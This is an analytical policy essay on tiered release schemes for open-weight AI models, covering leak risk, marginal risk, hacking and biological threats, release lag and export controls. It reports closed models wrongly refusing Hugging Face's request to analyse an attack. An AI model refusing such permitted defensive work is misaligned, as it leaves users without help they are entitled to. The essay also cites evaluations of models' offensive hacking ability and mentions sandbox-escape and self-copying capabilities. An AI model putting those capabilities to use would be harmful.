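Each scheduled model would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the company's intellectual property. Gupta, Fuller and Speer think that some models can meet all three conditions, but that the range of such models is narrow. That range could disappear if the best Chinese open model were too dangerous to pass the evaluation, because an American model might then have to be unsafe to compete with it. A deadline would also pressure evaluators to pass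 a model that was already due.

The trade depends on Congress offering the protection. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worry that a waiver for cooperation on safety would strengthen the largest developers. Regular open releases would partly address that worry, since smaller companies could build on the models. The largest developers have something to gain from the protection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing safe harbors would only partly protect agreements to slow AI development, a related kind of cooperation.

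### Chinese models as the reference line

The US government could also let American companies release models quickly as long as they were no more capable than the leading Chinese open ones. Such a release should add little risk beyond what the Chinese models already pose.

It is uncertain whether the government has considered this. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said publicly that the administration wants to support American open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

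The details of the voluntary federal review are less certain because the White House hasn't published them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several people briefed on White House meetings, who said the review doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities that would qualify a closed model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the framework is meant to restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering an extension to open-weight models. In July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) had cited an unnamed official who left room for further executive action.

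The reference line has much weaker support. It comes from a July press report that relied on one anonymous source, and it gives the essay *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* its title. It would be wrong to describe it as American policy. The design is still worth examining because officials would not have to choose an absolute level of acceptable risk.

The main problem is that the line moves whenever a Chinese company releases a better model. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen benchmarks. The previous open-weight leader, GLM 5.2, scored 51, and the top closed American model was only three points above K3. An unchanged American model with a score of 55 would have been over the line before K3's release and under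 it afterwards.

Officials would also have to decide whether the line moves when a model is announced or when its weights can be downloaded. Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July but planned to publish its full weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The download date would be safer, because if the announcement counted, an American company could release more capable weights before Moonshot did.

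Closed American models may also help raise the limit on open American ones. According to the Manhattan Institute, the president's science adviser said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3. If so, a closed American model helped produce an open Chinese one, which would then justify a more capable open American one. The UK AI Security Institute finds that the best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Under the rule, an American company could soon publish weights with abilities that only closed models had less than a year earlier. Brookings suggests that a Chinese model with the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos might be close, and the rule would then permit American open weights at that level too.

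A single index also leaves out the differences that matter most for safety, since two models can have the same average score while one is much better at hacking. A more defensible system would set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability and compare the models with their safeguards removed.

### One agent under each scheme

These schemes would treat the coding agent from the first comparison of caps and release controls very differently. Suppose a start-up has built such an agent with 30 billion parameters and wants to publish the weights. It scores 40 on the index where K3 scored 57, and has no unusual skill in biology or hacking. It can work for eight hours without supervision, changing files and spending money on cloud services. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can remove its safeguards.

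| Scheme | What decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | A safety case that holds without refusals | Public download |
| Toh and Jain | The highest of four axes, here autonomy | Tier 3, no public download |
| Thinking Machines | Risk added to existing open models, without safeguards | Public download, perhaps after a monitored period |
| Manhattan Institute | An independent evaluation, if the company claims the safe harbor | No duty for this start-up; a participant's version might be too weak to count |
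| Chinese reference line | Capability compared with Chinese open models | Quick release |

Toh and Jain would reach their result in more than one way. The agent's eight hours of unsupervised work put it at autonomy level 3. If the start-up offers it for autonomous operation, that declared use also sets a minimum of Tier 3. Even if both scores were 2, an evaluator could provisionally move the agent up because its safeguards can be removed.

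The other schemes are based mostly on the extra harm a model could do, so they would still take some account of autonomy. An agent that sends convincing scam messages all night may be more harmful than a smarter chatbot that waits for instructions. A good safety case would cover this, but a reference line based on one benchmark score might miss it completely.

On safeguards, Thinking Machines has the better approach, because Toh and Jain's rule would mark down nearly every open model alike.

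Toh and Jain's concern about autonomy is reasonable, but autonomy is hard to judge from weights alone because it depends partly on the software around the model. Suppose the start-up publishes the same weights without the agent software and calls them a teaching model. An assessor who looks only at the release as shipped might put it at level 0, since it only responds to prompts. A user could then connect the weights to a free agent program and have something close to the original product within hours. To account for this, the assessor would have to score the most autonomous system anyone could build with the weights, which would put many ordinary models in Tier 3.

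### How models leave their tiers

Fine-tuning creates a similar problem. An assessor may correctly put a model in Tier 1, but someone else can then train it to do something that belongs in Tier 3. Microsoft (2026) concedes, in a letter defending open weights, that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

A regulator can't realistically assess each derivative separately. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. At one working day each and 250 working days a year, one assessor would need about 600 years. A regulator could check only the most popular derivatives or those with extensive additional training, but someone planning an attack has no reason to upload theirs. The original model's tier therefore has to rest on worst-case tests of its weights.

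Models used together can also qualify for a higher tier than any of them would alone. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same codebases by running many older open-weight models in parallel. The firms may have benefited from knowing where Mythos had found flaws, so this doesn't prove that weak models can generally replace a strong one. But an assessor who tested each model separately could have placed them all in a low tier and missed what they could do together.

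Declared purpose is even easier to change, since the developer doesn't have to modify the model. A developer can call a model educational because education has fewer restrictions. Toh and Jain partly anticipate this by letting a stated purpose raise a system's tier but not lower it below what its capability or autonomy requires. Lying would therefore gain little if the capability and autonomy tests were accurate. It would still help with a general-purpose model, whose domain depends on what people use it for. Even an honest developer might publish a model for teaching statistics that a bank then uses for trading, and if downloads are anonymous, the developer might never find out.

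### Thresholds that change with time

The schemes also need a way to keep their boundaries up to date. Toh and Jain describe Tier 3 as "at or near the frontier", which is ambiguous. If the frontier means the best current systems, a dangerous model moves down to Tier 2 only because companies have built better ones. If it means a fixed level of dangerous ability, the model stays in Tier 3, but more ordinary models join it as methods improve, and the tier might eventually contain most models that businesses want to use.

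A fixed level is better for judging absolute danger, and it can still account for changes in society. Thinking Machines points out that a model may become safer to release after defenders have had time to prepare. For instance, if software companies have fixed the flaws that a model can find, regulators have a good reason to move it down a tier. The existence of a stronger closed model doesn't by itself justify such a move, because an attacker may have no access to that model.

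The Chinese reference line has a different fault, which is that it can only become more permissive. Chinese companies can't recall weights after publication, so today's strongest open model will still set a minimum next year. This makes sense if the test is marginal risk, but the American limit would depend on the least cautious foreign developer able to build a competitive model, and American officials could not lower it again.

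### The cost of each mistake

No test will put every model in the right tier. A regulator can allow the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous or block one that would have been safe. The first mistake is permanent. The regulator can correct the second by allowing the release later, but users lose the benefits in the meantime.

Suppose that p is the probability that a model is dangerous, L is the loss from releasing it if it is, and B is the benefit lost by withholding it if it is safe. Release is the better choice when

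p < B / (B + L)

If the possible loss is 99 times the benefit, the regulator should allow a model's release only when the chance of danger is below 1%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the limit is 10%. Nobody knows the benefit or the loss precisely for a real model, but because the limit depends on their ratio, the same test result could justify releasing a weak translation model and withholding a biology model.

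Toh and Jain's highest-axis rule already leans towards withholding. If a Tier 2 system has a 10% chance of wrongly scoring 3 on each of the four axes, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A fifth axis would raise it to 41%. This error rate may be acceptable for models that could cause a disaster, but it's high for a rule that would also cover coding tools and business software.

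Withholding weights can also reduce safety. During the July attack on Hugging Face, safeguards on closed frontier models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A regulator who counts only the attacks that open weights might enable would set B too low.

### Whether gated downloads can hold

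Özcan and colleagues' verified-access programme and the upper part of Toh and Jain's Tier 2 both allow gated downloads, in which only approved people receive the weights. This is the weakest part of either design, because a single leak can make the weights available to everyone, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

If n recipients each have an independent probability q of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

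1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Recipients | If each has a 0.1% yearly risk | If each has a 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain |

The probabilities are illustrative, and real recipients wouldn't all be equally careful. But a programme large enough to replace open release for academics would have hundreds or thousands of recipients, and one stolen laptop or poorly secured server would be enough to leak the weights.

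If a restricted model leaked, researchers who followed the rules would still have to renew their credentials and report how they used it, while anyone willing to use a stolen copy could ignore these requirements. The regulator couldn't regain control over who had access, but it could end the unequal treatment by opening the model to everyone.

The comparison with UK Biobank and dbGaP is only partly useful. Approved scientists have good reasons to protect health data, since a leak could damage their careers and end their access to future data, and similar penalties could make them more careful with weights. Developers could also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that investigators could identify the source of a leak. Özcan and colleagues want more research on watermarks and tracing but warn that people can still get around current methods. Even if investigators found the person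 responsible, punishing them wouldn't remove the leaked copies.

A temporary gate makes more sense. Ten well-protected laboratories could study a model for three months before its public release. Even if each had a 1% yearly risk of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak in that time would be only about 2.5%. The laboratories might find a reason to cancel the release. If the weights did leak, the public would have them a few weeks early. Gated downloads therefore suit models that a regulator expects to open to the public fairly soon, and small groups that need to work on the weights directly.

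Gated downloads don't suit a model whose public release would be unacceptable. The developer should keep that model's weights and let researchers work through a sandbox or hosted fine-tuning. Someone could still steal the weights from the developer, but there would be far fewer copies to protect. Toh and Jain claim only that their system would make frontier leaks rarer and more costly, which seems right for hosted models but is probably too optimistic for a gated download with a thousand recipients.

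## Whether tiered release can be safe

Even if a tier system works as its designers hope, with accurate tests, no leaks of restricted models, and most models qualifying for public download, attackers may still get a dangerous model published by a developer outside the system. The system also keeps some models from people who would use them for defence, and leaves the strongest ones with a few companies.

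American companies argued about restrictions on open models in July 2026. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta and Hugging Face, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 had signed, including OpenAI and Google, according to Microsoft.

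Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in a company post that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The signatories and Amodei are closer than their quarrel suggested. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt weaker models from testing. They differ mainly on timing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. For the most capable models, testing first makes more sense, since nobody can withdraw open weights after they have caused harm.

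### What one more model adds

Marginal risk is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

Suppose criminals using today's models would carry out 100 serious break-ins a month, and a new open model would raise the number to 110. If they switched to the new model for 60 of the 110, investigators would find it in 60 cases, even though it had added only ten break-ins.

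People often disagree about what belongs in the second forecast. A closed model that attackers can jailbreak belongs there, but with less weight than an open one, because its provider can cut attackers off. A model that somebody else is about to publish belongs there only from the day it comes out.

The Biden administration made this kind of comparison in a 2024 NTIA report and advised against restricting the wide availability of model weights at that time. NTIA saw serious dangers, including that rival countries could use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, but it also thought open models could strengthen cooperation with allies.

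Since then, the best closed models have become much better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps it has seen since it began tracking these abilities in 2023. Publishing weights at that level would probably add far more risk than a typical open release did in 2024. But the models people can already download have improved too, so an ordinary open model that trails them adds less risk than it would have then. The 2024 advice therefore still fits most open releases, though it fits worst when a model is well ahead of everything else publicly available.

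### Attack and defence in computer security

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

The signatories' best example is Hugging Face's use of the open model GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that the closed model the company tried first had misclassified the request as attempted hacking. A provider could avoid this mistake by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals, as most tier designs would allow. But a company may not have applied for vetting before it discovers a break-in. The example also shows that defenders don't always need the strongest weights, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models.

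Attackers get the same help. The Decoder reported that when the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together, the model assisted with offensive hacking without refusing. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

Software developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender's model that finds more flaws will therefore also give attackers more hints, at least until users install the updates.

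Low prices may help attackers more than defenders. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and estimates that the same run with DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost $1.19. A criminal who needs only one success could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repetition doesn't help with a step the model can't do at all. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into than these tests suggest.

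This evidence favours releasing strong hacking models in stages, so that defenders can fix flaws before anyone publishes similar weights. But old hospital equipment and home routers may get updates late or never, so some targets would remain exposed however long the developer waited.

### Biological weapons

Amodei expects a worse imbalance in biology. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Vaccinating a billion people takes far longer than sending a software fix to a billion devices, which a company can do in a day. If he's right, giving defenders the same model at the same time wouldn't make its release safe.

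Nobody knows how close current models are to this. A randomised trial published in 2026 gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let some use language models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. Those with language models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series. But few people in either group completed it, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also did not test newer models, or people who already had some training.

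The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about acting late. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one. He adds that most bioterrorists are bad at carrying out attacks, and that the median attack by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He writes that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that at the earlier stage somebody will kill two people with AI's help and the government will ban everything. He would rather wait for that moment than use up political goodwill on a ban that would fail today.

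Alexander admits that attacks are so rare that one might not happen while AI is only slightly helpful to attackers. He thinks more people would attempt them as AI made them easier, and that hacking alone would probably alarm governments enough.

A bigger problem with waiting is that a ban can't recall weights. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January that is slightly helpful to attackers, someone uses it in an attack in December, and the government bans open weights a month later. Everything that other developers published during that year would still be on people's computers, including models much more dangerous than the one that caused the alarm. Waiting works only if models improve little in the time it takes for an attack to happen and a government to respond. Waiting is a reasonable bet for hacking, where attacks happen every day, but a poor one for biology.

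The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that frontier models cannot be released openly and safely, because anyone can remove the safeguards and "nothing can fix this". He expects open models with the abilities of Mythos within a year, and thinks the realistic choices are to fix enough software in time or accept the damage. But he allows that a person can consistently favour open weights up to some threshold, which is the approach a tier system takes.

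He also quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who thinks most people who discuss open weights don't expect AI to become gravely dangerous. Different expectations about this explain much of the disagreement. Someone who thinks models will soon level off has little reason to build a top tier, while someone who expects an AI that can plan a pandemic will want a top tier that nobody can get around. Tests of what today's models can do can't settle what the next ones will be capable of.

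### How far open models trail closed ones

Release lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple way to calculate it:

lag = D − T

An open model's lag is the time from when a closed model first scored at least as high to the open model's release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

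Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed models on that scale by an average of four months, or eight points. Eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap in points can correspond to different lags in months because the lag measures how long ago a closed model reached a given score, while the points measure how far ahead the best closed models are now. If closed models have just made a big jump, the gap in points can grow before the lag in months does.

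The lag for a single model is also very uncertain. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. An average over several models is more reliable.

The British institute tested models' hacking ability in two ways. It first gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute then ran each model ten times on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

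| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026, GLM-5.2 only | General | 3.4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, two models from 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open models therefore seem to trail by more in hacking than in general ability, though it isn't clear whether that gap is still shrinking. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its figures may slightly overstate the lag. It also warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for biological weapons, where the lag would matter most.

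### What a delay gains

Suppose that a developer could publish a model's weights today but decides to wait. Let d be the delay it chooses and w the wait until somebody else publishes an equivalent. Then

time gained = the smaller of d and w

After w months, attackers can use the other model, so withholding the first one no longer protects anyone from that capability. The measured lags give a rough value for w when the developer has one of the best closed models.

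| Model held back | Chosen delay | Wait for an equivalent | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, general ability | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Frontier model, hacking | 12 months | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Frontier model, hacking | 3 months | 4 to 7 months | 3 months |
| Model no better than the best open one | 12 months | None | None |

In the second case, the developer could announce a delay of five years instead of one and still gain only four to seven months.

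Withholding weights still has value. Open models lag behind closed ones largely because the leading companies don't release their best weights. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers would have had them that month. Each new closed model also starts a new lag, so defenders always have a few months with abilities that aren't yet public.

The short wait also limits the harm from a delay. People who want to use the model for good purposes go without it for only four months if an equivalent then appears. The developer may lose more, because its potential users may stay with the rival that released first.

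The value of a four-month delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. A big software company can fix many serious flaws and send out updates, but four months is much too short to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. A delay by a single company is therefore a useful precaution against hacking but gives almost no protection against a new pathogen. Protection against biological threats depends on making w much longer, which no company can do alone.

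Companies that only sell access to their models can still unintentionally shorten w, because other developers can distill those models. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

A rule that covered every capable developer would make w longer. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks China might agree on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Without such an agreement, w depends on the rules in whichever country is least strict among those with a capable developer.

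### Models published abroad

An American tier system could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Moonshot denies that it distilled Fable to build the model, and Just Security quotes Nathan Lambert's view that Fable probably had no effect, given the timeline. The dates support him, because export controls had limited Fable's availability to less than three weeks in total by the time Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could still have learned from older American models.

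Many American companies already depend on Chinese open-weight models. In August, 60% of the text that Americans sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren (2026). American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. The coding company Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support.

In November, two Republican House committee chairmen published a report with 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says they want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor told the committees that it would explore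 phasing out Chinese models. The White House favours banning particular models over a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

These bans could protect the government from models with hidden flaws and from relying on a supplier in a rival country. They would do very little about misuse because, as Amodei points out, the people who want to carry out attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Just Security proposes testing every capable model, wherever it comes from, and admitting to the American market only those that pass. That would be fairer than judging models by nationality and would also catch dangerous American ones, but a criminal could still download a model that had failed.

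The committees also want a national programme to build American open models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to frontier models for training. Uren calls this a framework for domestic distillation and likes the idea. It would give American companies a better alternative to Chinese models, but it would also help open developers catch up with closed ones, which would shorten w. Congress could limit that effect by choosing which abilities the programme may copy, but the report's supporters want models that can compete with China's best, which are improving at hacking.

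China might lengthen the wait. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in early July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS sees the controls as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

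Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes a draft with two levels of control. China would prohibit exports of AI with strong abilities to attack computers, escape a sandbox or copy itself, unless it was already in the public domain. Other frontier models would need a licence if they had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need one. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, which would apply only if the developer had also trained the model on "important data".

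Open-source exports could get automatic licences, so the second level may be mostly paperwork. The first level could matter much more, because it would work like the top tier of a release scheme for hacking capabilities. If Chinese developers could no longer publish their most dangerous models, American companies that held theirs back would gain more time. But the draft doesn't clearly define what counts as exporting a model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists licensing technology abroad among the acts that companies already have to register in advance, and offering an open licence that foreigners can use might be one of them.

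The proposal has worried people in countries that rely on Chinese weights. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that Indian businesses face uncertainty about future releases from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. China's commerce ministry says the controls would not cover access through websites, apps and APIs. Foreign customers could therefore keep using the strongest Chinese models as a service but might not be able to run new ones on their own machines.

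National projects that build on open-weight models have few developers to choose from. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that six such projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, used models from the French company Mistral, and that Meta judged one of its own models unsuitable for open release in its current form. Meta's decision may have been sensible on safety grounds, but projects that build on its weights would have to find another developer's model.

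The American order on Fable in June had already made foreign governments nervous. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare calls both releases responses to the order. Nobody can train a model like GLM-5.2 in a day, so only the timing and advertising could have been a response, but these still show what worried customers. Another Lawfare article compares open weights to the cheap telecoms equipment that China once supplied to poorer countries, which left them dependent on Chinese companies for everything that went with it. A country that has downloaded the weights is safer than those countries were, but it still needs somebody to build the next version.

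### Who controls the strongest models

If the top tier is closed, a few companies decide who may use the most capable models, for what purposes and at what price. Alexander writes that open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because only an open model can really belong to its user. The letter's signatories add that a few closed providers become single points of failure, as Fable's customers discovered in June.

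The size of the problem depends on how long each model stays in the closed top tier. At present a company keeps a general capability to itself for about four months, so customers who dislike its prices or rules can wait for an open alternative. An international agreement that made this period much longer would make withholding weights far more effective against attackers, but it would also take away that option and remove much of the competition that restrains closed companies. A government that wanted such an agreement could require those companies to serve all qualified customers on equal terms, but it would then have to supervise them closely.

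thezvi replies that people may lose more freedom if developers publish dangerous weights. Once anyone can run such a model, he argues, governments will either lose control or turn to mass surveillance to keep it. That is speculative, but it fits with Alexander's prediction of a sudden ban after the first attack. A narrow limit on a few models now might leave open developers with more freedom than a panicked law later.

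Each side also accuses the other of protecting its profits. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with cheaper open ones, so critics say it exaggerates the dangers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

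The signatories have interests too, and most of them would gain if models became cheap. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Meta is an exception to the claim in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API, with a score close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Ordinary software companies would also gain from cheap models, and their trade group urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open weights (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

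Whether a proposal would burden its supporters is a better guide to its credibility than their motives. Amodei's chip controls and action against distillation would mostly hurt Anthropic's competitors, so they deserve more suspicion than his mandatory tests, which Anthropic's own models would also have to pass. The signatories ask for public computing power and fewer restrictions, which would help many of them. Their admission that developers can't control weights after release is more convincing because it weakens their own case.
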